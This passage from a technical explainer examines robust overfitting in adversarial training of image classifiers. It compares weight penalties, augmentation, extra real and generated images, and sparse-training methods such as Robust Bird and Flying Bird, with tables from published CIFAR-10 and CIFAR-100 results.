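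Any other remedy, including pruning, therefore has to do better than early stopping, which means beating the best checkpoint of plain adversarial training and not only the final one.

### Penalties on the weights

Regularisation usually means adding a penalty λΩ(w) to the training loss, where λ sets its strength. The two common choices are

$$\Omega_1(w)=\sum_i|w_i|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Omega_2(w)=\sum_i w_i^2,$$

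known as the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties. Their gradients act differently on small weights. The ℓ2 penalty pulls on each weight in proportion to its size, so a weight of 0.01 feels a hundredth of the pull on a weight of 1, and shrinks ever more slowly. The ℓ1 penalty pulls equally hard on both, which can take the small weight all the way to zero. The ℓ1 penalty is thus an old way of making a model sparse.

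Rice and colleagues tried both penalties, two kinds of data augmentation and a large set of extra images on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, searching for the best setting of each method. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for a PreActResNet-18. In the first row, "final" means the checkpoint chosen using held-out images.

| Method | Best | Final | Late drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
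| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4 | 47.0 | 4.4 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6 | 44.8 | 8.8 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 | 2.8 |
| Extra pseudo-labelled images | 59.8 | 52.9 | 6.9 |

(The paper's main table prints the ℓ2 difference as 55.2, a misprint for 8.8. Its appendix has a final accuracy equivalent to 48.6% but the same difference of 8.8 points, which fits only 44.8%.)

The ℓ1 penalty was an early test of sparsity as a remedy, and it worked less well than early stopping. Its best checkpoint was 1.7 points less robust than the early-stopped model, and its final checkpoint was 6.1 points less robust. This late drop of 4.4 points is smaller than the 7.17 points that Lin measured for plain PGD training with the same architecture, but much of the difference comes from the ℓ1 model's lower peak and only some from a better final model.

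Stronger ℓ1 penalties eliminated robust overfitting but made the network much worse on both the training and test sets. Rice and colleagues tried four strengths, from 5·10⁻⁶ to 5·10⁻³. Robust accuracy still declined late in training at the two weaker settings, while at the two stronger ones the training and test curves coincided, leaving practically no generalisation gap. Strong ℓ2 penalties had the same effect. Both the late decline and the generalisation gap can therefore disappear simply because the network no longer learns much.

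The ℓ1 result is weak evidence against pruning, because an ℓ1 penalty also shrinks the large weights that the network relies on, while a mask removes some weights and leaves the others free to grow. The loss of peak accuracy may come from that shrinkage. Gradient steps also tend to leave weights near zero rather than exactly at zero, and Rice and colleagues don't report how many weights reached zero.

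Making the whole network narrower is another way to limit what it can memorise. Rice and colleagues trained WideResNets of many widths and found that robust accuracy dropped considerably late in training at every width. With a width factor of 20, the widest they tried, it fell from 58.2% at the best checkpoint to 51.2% at the end. With the usual factor of 10, it fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. The narrower network had a slightly larger drop, 8.2 points compared with 7.0, which suggests that having fewer weights is not enough to prevent robust overfitting.

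### Altering the training images

Data augmentation gives the network a slightly different version of each image each time it trains on that image. The usual method for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border and crops the result to a random 32-by-32 square. Cutout blanks out a patch of the image. Mixup blends two images and their labels, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog.

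Rice and colleagues tested cutout with patches from 2 to 20 pixels wide. Robust accuracy declined at every size, though less with larger patches, and a width of 14 gave the best final result. With mixup, robust test accuracy fluctuated a lot but tended to rise throughout training, so part of the 2.8-point difference in the table is noise. Mixup also reduced standard accuracy more, to an average of 76.7% at the end, compared with 81.8% for the early-stopped model. Adding early stopping to either method gave about the same robust accuracy as early stopping alone.

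Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) by combining augmentation with weight averaging. They trained a WideResNet with TRADES for 400 epochs and cut the learning rate two-thirds of the way through. Padding and cropping led to robust overfitting, as did cutout, but Mixup and CutMix did not. Without weight averaging, none of the augmentations reached a higher peak robust accuracy than padding and cropping, which agrees with Rice and colleagues' findings.

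With weight averaging, robust accuracy still fell slowly after the learning-rate cut when networks were trained with padding and cropping, but it kept rising until the end of training with mixup or CutMix. Averaged mixup networks overtook averaged networks trained with padding and cropping, although without averaging, mixup's peak was clearly lower.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by comparing weight averaging to an ensemble, a group of networks that vote on each image. Suppose two checkpoints each classify 55% of the attacked images correctly, but not the same 55%. Combining them can correct some errors that only one of them makes. If the later checkpoint's accuracy has fallen to 48%, combining them helps less. Rebuffi and colleagues found that successive checkpoints had the same overall accuracy but differed in their predictions for individual images, which supports this explanation.

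When both used weight averaging, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 3.06 points over padding and cropping, while mixup gained only 0.91 points. The attacks in this comparison were at least as strong as AutoAttack. The best CutMix model reached 60.07%, and the previous record without additional data was 57.14%. Preventing the late decline in robust accuracy therefore helped little until the researchers also had a way to use the later checkpoints.

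### Why robust learning needs more data

A simple two-class problem shows why a classifier may need many more examples to withstand attacks than to recognise unaltered images. Each image has d = 3,072 inputs, and each input equals the label y (+1 or −1) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 8. A classifier can identify the class reliably from all the inputs together, although any single input carries almost no information about it.

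The classifier uses as its weights the average of y·x over n training images. Each weight is then

$$w_i = 1+\frac{8}{\sqrt n}\,g_i,$$

where gᵢ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The score for the correct class of a new image is yΣwᵢxᵢ, which averages about 3,072, and the classifier is right when the score is positive. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε lowers the score by εΣ|wᵢ|.

On unaltered images, the errors in the weights mostly cancel, because they raise the score about as often as they lower it. Under attack, every error adds to the damage, because the attacker chooses the direction of the change for each input separately.

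With ten training images and ε = 0.5, the attack lowers the score by about 3,340, which is more than the average score. Standard accuracy is about 99%, but robust accuracy is about 41%. With a hundred images, the weights are more accurate and the attack lowers the score by only about 1,660, so robust accuracy is also about 99%. Schmidt and colleagues analysed problems of this kind in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues write in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that this work established that the amount of data needed for robustness can grow as a power of the number of inputs.

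This explains why robust test accuracy stays low on small datasets, but not why it peaks and then falls. The classifier in the example is fitted in a single step, so its accuracy can't fall later in training. Memorisation probably links dataset size to robust overfitting, because a network trained on many more different images can't lower its loss much by memorising a few of them.

### Half a million extra images

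The last row of Rice and colleagues' table shows the effect of more data. They took 500,000 images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection and pseudo-labelled them, meaning that an ordinary classifier predicted the labels. Half of every training batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the new images.

With extra data, the best checkpoint reached 59.8% robust accuracy, 6.5 points above the best checkpoint of plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 alone. The smoothed learning curve stayed fairly flat afterwards, but robust accuracy varied by almost 10 points between epochs, so the average of the last five epochs was no better than the early-stopped model without extra data. Choosing a good checkpoint still mattered, mainly to avoid an epoch with unusually low robust accuracy.

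Rebuffi and colleagues also added 500,000 pseudo-labelled images from the same collection, this time with a WideResNet, and robust overfitting disappeared. Weight averaging then raised robust accuracy further. Very large networks also gain a lot from extra images. RobustBench lists two models from 2020 with the same architecture, a WideResNet with 70 layers and 16 times the base width. The one trained with extra data has 65.87% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% for the other.

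These extra images suit the task unusually well because CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of the same collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Most image datasets have no matching supply of half a million more images.

### Images from generative models

Rebuffi and colleagues trained several generative models on CIFAR-10's own training set to produce similar new images, which they used as additional data. Images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, worked best. With a million of them, a classifier reached 63.58% robust accuracy, and adding CutMix raised this to 64.20%.

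The generative model was trained on no images beyond those the classifier already had, so it isn't obvious why this should help. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from diversity. They took samples of 10,000 altered or added images and found each image's closest match in CIFAR-10's combined training and test sets. Ideally, the match would be a test image as often as a training image, after adjusting for the different sizes of the two sets. Images from 80 Million Tiny Images came close to this. Mixup, cutout and CutMix mostly produced images close to the training set, which limits how much the network can learn from them about new photographs.

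Later work used far more generated images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), by Gowal and colleagues, used 100 million. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used up to 50 million from a newer diffusion model, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson and colleagues, used 300 million. The table uses RobustBench's listings to compare their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 with those of the million-image models. Robust accuracy is the lowest known for each model, and the numbers after "WideResNet" are the depth and the width factor.

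| Architecture | Generated images | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 1 million (2021) | 83.53 | 56.66 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million (2021) | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million (2021) | 87.33 | 60.73 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million (2021) | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million (2023) | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million (2021) | 88.54 | 64.20 |
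| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million (2021) | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million (2023) | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million (2024) | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The number of images matters less than their quality. Increasing the number from one million to 100 million raised robust accuracy by only 1.8 to 2.7 points, depending on the architecture. With a WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy was almost four points higher with 20 million images from the newer diffusion model than with 100 million older ones. Other training details also changed, so the images may not explain the whole difference. However, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that low-quality synthetic images limit the benefit of adding more.

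RobustBench gives one score per model and no learning curves, so these results don't show how the late drop in robust accuracy shrinks as the number of generated images grows. The available evidence is coarser. Without extra images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 typically falls by five to eight points late in training. With 500,000 extra real images, the drop disappears or nearly does. For generated images, *PUMA* (Maroto and Frossard, 2024) cites earlier work as showing that large quantities avoid robust overfitting and that robustness keeps improving up to 50 million images. These results don't establish how many images are enough, or whether a small network needs more than a large one.

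### Less repetition, less memorisation

Maroto and Frossard's experiments suggest that generated images prevent the decline because the network sees each image fewer times. They trained a ResNet-18 for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and a million generated images. Each epoch used 50,000 images, 70% of them generated. The network therefore saw each generated image 14 times on average and each original image 120 times, compared with 200 times for every image in ordinary adversarial training for 200 epochs. With tens of millions of generated images, most appear only once, which leaves hardly any opportunity to memorise them.

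Maroto and Frossard found that removing hard images helps less when data are plentiful, as would be expected if memorising those images contributes to robust overfitting. They ranked the training images by how often a network misclassified them, much as Lee and colleagues did, and removed the hardest. For the first 100 to 150 epochs, this gave higher robust accuracy than removing the same number of images at random. By the end of training it gave lower robust accuracy, and the disadvantage grew with the share of images removed.

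Removing the hardest 12% of images changed final-epoch robust accuracy from 58.57% to 58.40%, a difference within the variation between runs, and lowered standard accuracy from 87.87% to 86.05%. In Lee and colleagues' experiments without generated images, removing the hardest fifth raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points. Hard images may do harm only when training repeats them often enough for the network to memorise them, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different architectures and attacks.

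PUMA, Maroto and Frossard's method, removes the images farthest from the decision boundary and uses a smaller attack budget for those closest to it. Standard accuracy rose to 91.37%, while robust accuracy stayed almost the same at 58.53%. This fits Dong and colleagues' argument that a full-strength attack may make the labels of ambiguous images wrong. All these robust accuracies were measured with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based method, and would probably be lower under AutoAttack.

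### The most robust models in 2026

In early April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 topped RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for ε = 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy. A few months later, the ranking contained 98 models, none published after 2024 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). The record is therefore about two years old, although researchers may have trained more robust models without submitting them.

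Bunzel instead names MeanSparse as the most robust model, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse takes Bartoldson and colleagues' network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. Despite its name, it doesn't remove weights. RobustBench lists a lower figure, 73.10%, from an attack that replaces the gradient of the added operation with an approximation. Under that attack, MeanSparse no longer outperforms the original network.

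All the leading models depend on generated images. Among the entries that list neither extra nor generated data, the highest robust accuracy is 58.09%, more than 15 points below the record. The 60.07% that Rebuffi and colleagues reported with CutMix is also far below it. Early stopping can't close this gap. It avoids the drop in robust accuracy late in training, but the best checkpoint still does much worse on new images than on the training set.

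Robust overfitting probably no longer limits the leading models directly, because they train on hundreds or thousands of times as many images as CIFAR-10 contains. That is well beyond the 500,000 at which the late decline vanished in Rebuffi and colleagues' runs. Overfitting still limits these models indirectly, because generating and training on so many images takes a good generative model and a lot of computing time. Researchers who have only the original 50,000 images, or who can't train for that long, still need another remedy.

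Even the leading robust models have lower standard accuracy than ordinary networks. Bartoldson and colleagues' network classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly, while the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.50%. Across the CIFAR-10 ranking, robust models are on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

More images and larger networks should raise robust accuracy further, but not to 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* describes scaling experiments on CIFAR-10, apparently by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which robust accuracy levels off near 90%. No model on RobustBench comes close to 90%, so that figure must be an extrapolation. Part of the remaining error arises because the attacks sometimes change a photograph so much that people misclassify it too.

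## How is a network kept sparse during adversarial training?

A researcher who can't add half a million images can instead give the network fewer weights to memorise with. Pruning a network after training comes too late for this, so the mask has to be in place while adversarial training runs. Applying a mask is simple. With learning rate η, each update becomes

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(m\odot\nabla_\theta L),$$

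so a weight whose mask entry is zero gets no update and stays at zero. PGD attacks the masked network, and everything else stays the same.

*Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen et al.) proposes two approaches to choosing the mask. Robust Bird fixes the mask before adversarial training starts (static sparsity), while two versions of Flying Bird keep changing it during training (dynamic sparsity).

### Robust Bird

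Robust Bird shortens the search for a lottery ticket by relying on an earlier observation about ordinary training, that the set of largest weights changes little after the first epochs. It works as follows:

1. Train the dense network on unaltered images for one epoch.
2. Record the mask that magnitude pruning would produce at the target sparsity, but leave the network dense.
3. Measure the Hamming distance between this mask and the previous epoch's, which counts the entries where they differ.
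4. Repeat until the last few distances are all below 0.1.
5. Reset the weights to their starting values, apply the latest mask and train adversarially for 200 epochs.

A threshold of 0.1 makes sense only if the distance is the fraction of all mask entries that differ. The masks 1100100000 and 1100000100 differ in two of ten places, so their distance is 0.2. This definition makes the test weaker as sparsity rises. Two masks at a distance of 0.1 share three quarters of their remaining weights at 80% sparsity, half at 90%, and none at 95%. So at the highest sparsity that Chen and colleagues tried, the rule would stop the search almost immediately, whether or not the mask had settled.

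Surprisingly, a network trained without adversarial examples can supply a good mask for adversarial training. When Chen and colleagues searched for masks with adversarial training instead, robust accuracy was slightly lower. They suggest that ordinary training develops the important connections sooner. They also argue that Robust Bird starts adversarial training in a flatter part of the loss landscape, but their plots show networks at 30% sparsity, far below the 80% and 90% in their main experiments.

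### One Flying Bird update by hand

Flying Bird can restore a removed weight that turns out to matter, which a static mask can't do. It uses a rule from RigL, a method for ordinary training introduced in *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019). Training starts from a random mask. Every 2,000 batches, the algorithm removes a share k of the remaining weights, those with the smallest absolute values, and restores the same number of missing weights, those with the largest gradients. A missing weight has a gradient even though its value is zero, because the loss would change if the weight moved away from zero.

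Take a layer of ten weights at 60% sparsity, with k at 50%:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Old weight | 0.42 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.70 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| New mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
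| New weight | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four weights remain, so the algorithm removes two, −0.03 at position 3 and −0.08 at position 8. Among the six positions that were already empty, positions 5 and 9 have the largest gradients in absolute value, so the algorithm restores the weights there. It sets them to zero, which leaves the network's output unchanged. If their gradients stay the same, the next step at a learning rate of 0.1, ignoring momentum, moves them to 0.07 and −0.04.

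Position 3 has a larger gradient than position 9, but Chen and colleagues don't allow a weight to return in the same update that removed it. RigL allows this, so it would have activated position 3 instead of position 9.

The share k starts at 50% and shrinks along a cosine curve. If the curve ends with training, then

$$k(t)=0.25\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

where t is the current batch and T the total number of batches. Halfway through, k is 25%. With 45,000 training images in batches of 128, there are about 35 updates in 200 epochs, and together they restore nearly nine times as many weights as the network holds at any moment. At 80% sparsity that is 1.75 times the number of weights in the dense network, counting repeats. Flying Bird therefore has few weights at a time, but it can try out a large part of the dense network along the way.

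Evci and colleagues tested how much this searching helps in ordinary training, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 80% sparsity. A fixed random mask gave 70.6% accuracy, and a small dense network with the same number of weights gave 72.1%. Moving connections at random raised accuracy to 72.9%, and choosing them by gradient, as RigL does, raised it to 74.6%. When trained five times as long, RigL reached 76.6%, close to the full dense network's 76.8%. Longer training is less attractive in adversarial training because it also gives robust overfitting more time to develop.

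### How Flying Bird+ adjusts its size

Flying Bird removes and restores equal numbers of weights, so the network's sparsity stays constant. Flying Bird+ lets the two numbers differ. After every epoch, it records the robust loss on the validation set and the robust generalisation gap between the training and validation sets. If the gap has grown in most of the recent epochs (for example, more than three of the last five), the algorithm treats this as overfitting and removes more weights than usual at the next update. If the validation loss has stopped improving, it treats this as underfitting and restores more weights than usual.

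The published description has two problems. First, a flat validation loss triggers extra growth in the text, but the pseudocode counts the epochs in which the loss rises. Second, the validation loss and the gap usually increase together during robust overfitting, so the pseudocode would trigger extra pruning and extra growth at once. The net effect would be more pruning, because the pruning adjustment is eight times as large.

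The reported size of the adjustment also seems implausibly small. The pseudocode multiplies the pruning share, k, by 1 + δ, and the appendix sets δ to 0.4%. With 1,000 remaining weights and k at 30%, Flying Bird+ would then remove 301 weights instead of 300. Even if this adjustment were made at every update, it would shrink the network by at most about 3.5% over the whole run. Yet the finished Flying Bird+ networks need only about half the operations of the corresponding Flying Bird networks. Perhaps δ was 0.4, which would remove 420 weights in this example. The released code is worth checking before trying to reproduce the method.

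### Masks chosen before training

Chen and colleagues compared their methods with several ways to choose a static mask that need less computation. The simplest removes weights at random. Ideal gas quotas (IGQ) first calculates how many weights each layer should keep, then removes weights at random within each layer. Flying Bird uses IGQ to choose its starting mask.

SNIP scores each weight of the untrained network by how much its removal should change the loss. Setting a weight θᵢ to zero changes it by −θᵢ, so to a first approximation the loss changes by θᵢ times its gradient gᵢ. SNIP removes the weights with the smallest

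$$|\theta_i\,g_i|.$$

SNIP can keep very different weights from magnitude pruning. In the table above, the four remaining weights have scores of 0.042, 0.018, 0.0054 and 0.012. SNIP would remove the weight of 0.27 at position 6, one of the two largest, because the loss barely depends on it, and would keep the weight of −0.03 at position 3. GraSP is instead designed to preserve the flow of gradients through the network, and SynFlow chooses its mask without using any data.

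One-shot magnitude pruning does not save resources during training, because it first trains the dense network adversarially to the end. It then removes the smallest weights across the whole network in a single step and trains the remaining sparse network.

*Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets* (2022) describes a mask designed to make the sparse network learn the same way as the dense one. As more weights remain, the sparse network's test accuracy curves approach those of the dense network. This goal is sensible for compression but odd for preventing robust overfitting, since a sparse network that perfectly imitated the dense one would presumably overfit too.

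### Bayesian connectivity sampling

Özdenizci and Legenstein (2021), in *Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling*, also change the mask during adversarial training, but a connection disappears when its weight tries to change sign. The mechanism comes from Bellec, Kappel and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Rewiring*. Each connection i has a fixed sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1, and a parameter θᵢ that training adjusts. The network's weight is

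$$w_i=\begin{cases}s_i\theta_i & \text{if }\theta_i\ge 0,\\ 0 & \text{if }\theta_i<0.\end{cases}$$

Active connections follow the update

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\frac{\partial E}{\partial\theta_i}-\eta\alpha+\sqrt{2\eta\tau}\,\nu_i.$$

E is the training loss, and Özdenizci and Legenstein use a robust loss here. The constant α sets the strength of an ℓ1 penalty. The last term adds random noise, where νᵢ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the "temperature" τ sets the strength of the noise.

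Suppose a connection has the sign −1 and θᵢ = 0.02, so its weight is −0.02, and an update lowers θᵢ by 0.03. Ordinary training would move the weight past zero to +0.01. In this algorithm, θᵢ becomes −0.01 and the connection switches off. The algorithm then picks another inactive connection at random and starts it at zero, which keeps the number of active connections constant.

The training is called "Bayesian" because, with the right amount of noise, it samples many networks instead of converging on one good one. Each network is sampled roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, which depends on how well it fits the data and on a prior that favors sparse networks. The rewiring therefore continues even after accuracy has levelled off.

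Özdenizci and Legenstein's algorithm chooses new connections at random, so it never has to compute gradients for the missing ones. Flying Bird does, but only once every 2,000 batches. Özdenizci and Legenstein also trained networks with a fixed mask that had the same number of connections in each layer as their algorithm had ended up with. The rewired networks did better, so the benefit doesn't come only from how the connections are divided among the layers.

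### Recent uses of sparsity

Some newer methods change the number of weights on a schedule. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) includes two of them, GraNet and MEST, in a comparison. GraNet starts with more weights than the target and removes more than it restores until it reaches the target. MEST starts with some extra weights and gradually removes them. Unlike Flying Bird+, neither method checks for overfitting. The comparison covers image corruptions such as noise and blur, not adversarial attacks, so it doesn't show whether either method would help in adversarial training.

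Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, found it infeasible to train very sparse spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in on-off pulses, adversarially from the start. Instead, they trained a conventional dense network adversarially and pruned it. They then transferred its weights and pruning mask to a spiking network, which they trained for another 80 epochs with the mask frozen. They used a perturbation budget of 2/255, at which robust overfitting is usually mild.

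The updates can be sparse instead of the network. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) starts from a pretrained vision transformer and finds that 5% of its parameters receive 67.7% of the total adversarial gradient. The method updates only a small set of parameters and leaves the rest at their pretrained values. The resulting network is still dense, but fewer trainable parameters are available for memorising images.

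### What "80% sparse" leaves out

Two networks with the same sparsity can need very different amounts of computation, depending on which layers lose weights. In the usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, a filter in the early layers slides over 32 × 32 positions, so each of its weights is used in 1,024 multiplications per image. In the last layers there are only 4 × 4 positions, so each weight is used in 16. Removing an early weight therefore saves 64 times as much arithmetic. Evci and colleagues' ResNet-50 at 80% sparsity needed 23% of the dense network's operations when nearly all layers were equally sparse, and 42% when the smaller layers kept a larger share of their weights.

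The table shows Chen and colleagues' operation counts for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, converted to percentages of the dense network's counts. "Use" means classifying one image, and "training" includes the search for a mask.

| Method | Use, 80% sparsity | Training, 80% sparsity | Use, 90% sparsity | Training, 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense network | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Random mask | 20.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
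| GraSP | 24.2 | 24.2 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Robust Bird | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.0 | 17.3 |
| One-shot magnitude pruning | 25.1 | 125.1 | 13.6 | 113.6 |
| IGQ | 31.0 | 31.0 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| SNIP | 31.3 | 31.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| SynFlow | 33.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Flying Bird | 31.0 | 31.0 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Flying Bird+ | 15.5 | 15.5 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

The sparsity in a Flying Bird+ network's label is only its sparsity at the start of training. The network labeled "80%" finishes with half the operations of Flying Bird at 80%, and fewer than Flying Bird at 90%, so a fair comparison would use a much sparser Flying Bird network. If Flying Bird+ overfits less than Flying Bird at the same label, that may simply be because it is smaller.

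The small dense network isn't a perfect control either. If every layer were narrower by the same factor, a network with a fifth of the weights would need about a fifth of the operations, not 9%. Chen and colleagues must have shrunk some layers more than others, or ended up with fewer weights than they intended. One of their tests of Flying Bird+ also has a labelling error. Its caption gives an initial sparsity of 80%, but one row is identical to the 90% result in the main table.

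### How much computation does sparsity save?

Chen and colleagues count a backward pass through the network as two forward passes. By that count, adversarial training takes 33 forward passes for each training image, with three for each of the ten PGD steps and three for the weight update, while ordinary training takes three. Robust Bird's search needs little computation because it uses unaltered images. The paper describes the search as taking a few epochs, but the operation counts include about 50, which still add only 2.3% of the computation used in dense adversarial training.

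Flying Bird+ reportedly saved 87.83% of training operations on VGG-16 and 86.94% on ResNet-18, though the abstract attributes the first figure to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Both savings are probably too high. The reported training total is exactly what a network of Flying Bird+'s final size would need for all 200 epochs, but the network starts out as large as Flying Bird's. On CIFAR-10 at 80% sparsity, Flying Bird+ probably needs between 15.5% and 31% of the operations used in dense training.

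A single-step attack saves a similar amount of computation without a mask. It cuts the number of forward passes from 33 to six, an 82% reduction, but can cause catastrophic overfitting. Chen and colleagues suggest combining single-step training with sparsity.

### Speed on real hardware

All these savings are in arithmetic operations, and Chen and colleagues report no running times. Unstructured sparsity often saves little or no time on a graphics processor. A modern Nvidia chip gets most of its computing power from Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and irregularly scattered zeros usually prevent a program from using them. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), an H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second on its Tensor Cores and about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip.

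At those speeds, a sparse network that can't use the Tensor Cores breaks even only if it needs less than about 6% of the dense network's operations. None of the masked networks in the table needs that few, and even Flying Bird+ at 90% needs 8.6%. The break-even point is approximate because small networks rarely reach a chip's top speed, but Wu, Xiao and colleagues also describe making full use of sparsity during training as a difficult research problem.

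Nvidia's chips support one regular pattern, 2:4 sparsity, which keeps two of every four consecutive weights. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) puts the gain at nearly a factor of two. However, this pattern is only 50% sparse, and it works better for running a network than for training one. As *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains, the backward pass multiplies by the transposed weights, in which the groups of four no longer line up with the order the chip requires. Adversarial training would run into this problem at every PGD step, because each step includes a backward pass.

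Other chips handle scattered zeros better. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) recommends Loihi 2, a processor modelled on the brain, especially for networks that are at least 90% sparse. On ordinary processors, removing whole channels or blocks is more promising, and Chen and colleagues named this as their next step.

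## Does sparsity reduce the late drop in robust accuracy?

Even if sparsity saves no time on real hardware, a sparse network could be worth training if it lost less robustness late in training. Nearly all the evidence comes from Chen and colleagues. In their ResNet-18 runs, removing 80% or more of the weights made the late drop much smaller, while removing 40% made little difference. But in a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, and in most of the VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-100, the drop was larger at 80% sparsity than without pruning.

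### The experiments

Chen and colleagues trained their networks adversarially for 200 epochs at ε = 8/255, using ten-step PGD with a step size of 2/255, and tested them with twenty-step PGD. They chose the best checkpoint using a tenth of the training images, held out for validation. This avoids the slight bias in Rice and colleagues' results, which comes from choosing the checkpoint on the test set. But Chen and colleagues' late drops are noisier, because the final figure comes from the last checkpoint alone rather than an average over five epochs.

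The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, but its tables allow a rough estimate of the noise. For Robust Bird at 90% sparsity on CIFAR-100, one table gives a late drop of 2.43 points and another gives 1.69, apparently with identical settings. For Flying Bird+ on CIFAR-10, the main results are 4.19 points at 80% sparsity and 1.61 at 90%, while a separate test of how often to change the mask gives 2.80 at the default interval, though that test may have used a different starting mask. A difference of about a point between two pruning methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better. A fall from 7.49 points to 1.61 is much too large to be explained by this noise.

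### How much sparsity does it take?

The table gives the late drop under twenty-step PGD, in percentage points, for the two dynamic methods. The percentages for Flying Bird+ describe only the start of training. A dash means the paper gives no result.

| Network and dataset | Method | Dense | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Flying Bird | 7.49 | – | 7.62 | 5.25 | 2.87 | 1.16 |
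| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Flying Bird+ | 7.49 | 7.80 | 6.28 | 4.19 | 1.61 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Flying Bird | 7.31 | 6.83 | 6.35 | 4.64 | 2.57 | – |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Flying Bird+ | 7.31 | 6.87 | 5.57 | 3.29 | 2.10 | – |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | Flying Bird | 5.08 | – | – | 1.34 | – | – |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | Flying Bird+ | 5.08 | – | – | 1.25 | – | – |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Flying Bird | 5.60 | 5.17 | 4.37 | 3.78 | 2.90 | – |
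| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Flying Bird+ | 5.60 | 5.57 | 3.77 | 3.01 | 2.13 | – |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Flying Bird | 4.70 | 5.02 | 5.39 | 4.79 | 4.73 | – |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Flying Bird+ | 4.70 | 5.31 | 5.70 | 3.90 | 2.97 | – |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | Flying Bird | 7.90 | – | – | 8.55 | 8.11 | – |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | Flying Bird+ | 7.90 | – | – | 8.52 | 7.33 | – |

(For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with Flying Bird at 60%, the paper prints 5.99, but the two accuracies beside it differ by 5.39.)

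Moderate sparsity hardly reduces the drop. At 40% sparsity, the drop is larger than the dense network's in three of the seven results and at most half a point smaller in the other four. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, most of the reduction comes between 60% and 90% sparsity. At 95%, the drop almost disappears, mostly because the network's final accuracy is higher and partly because its peak accuracy is lower.

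According to the paper's abstract, sparsity reduces robust overfitting on CIFAR-100 by "4.02%", which is a difference in percentage points. With Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity, the drop in robust accuracy shrank from 7.31 to 3.29 points, a 55% reduction. At the same sparsity, the drop shrank by 44% on CIFAR-10 and by 75% on Tiny-ImageNet.

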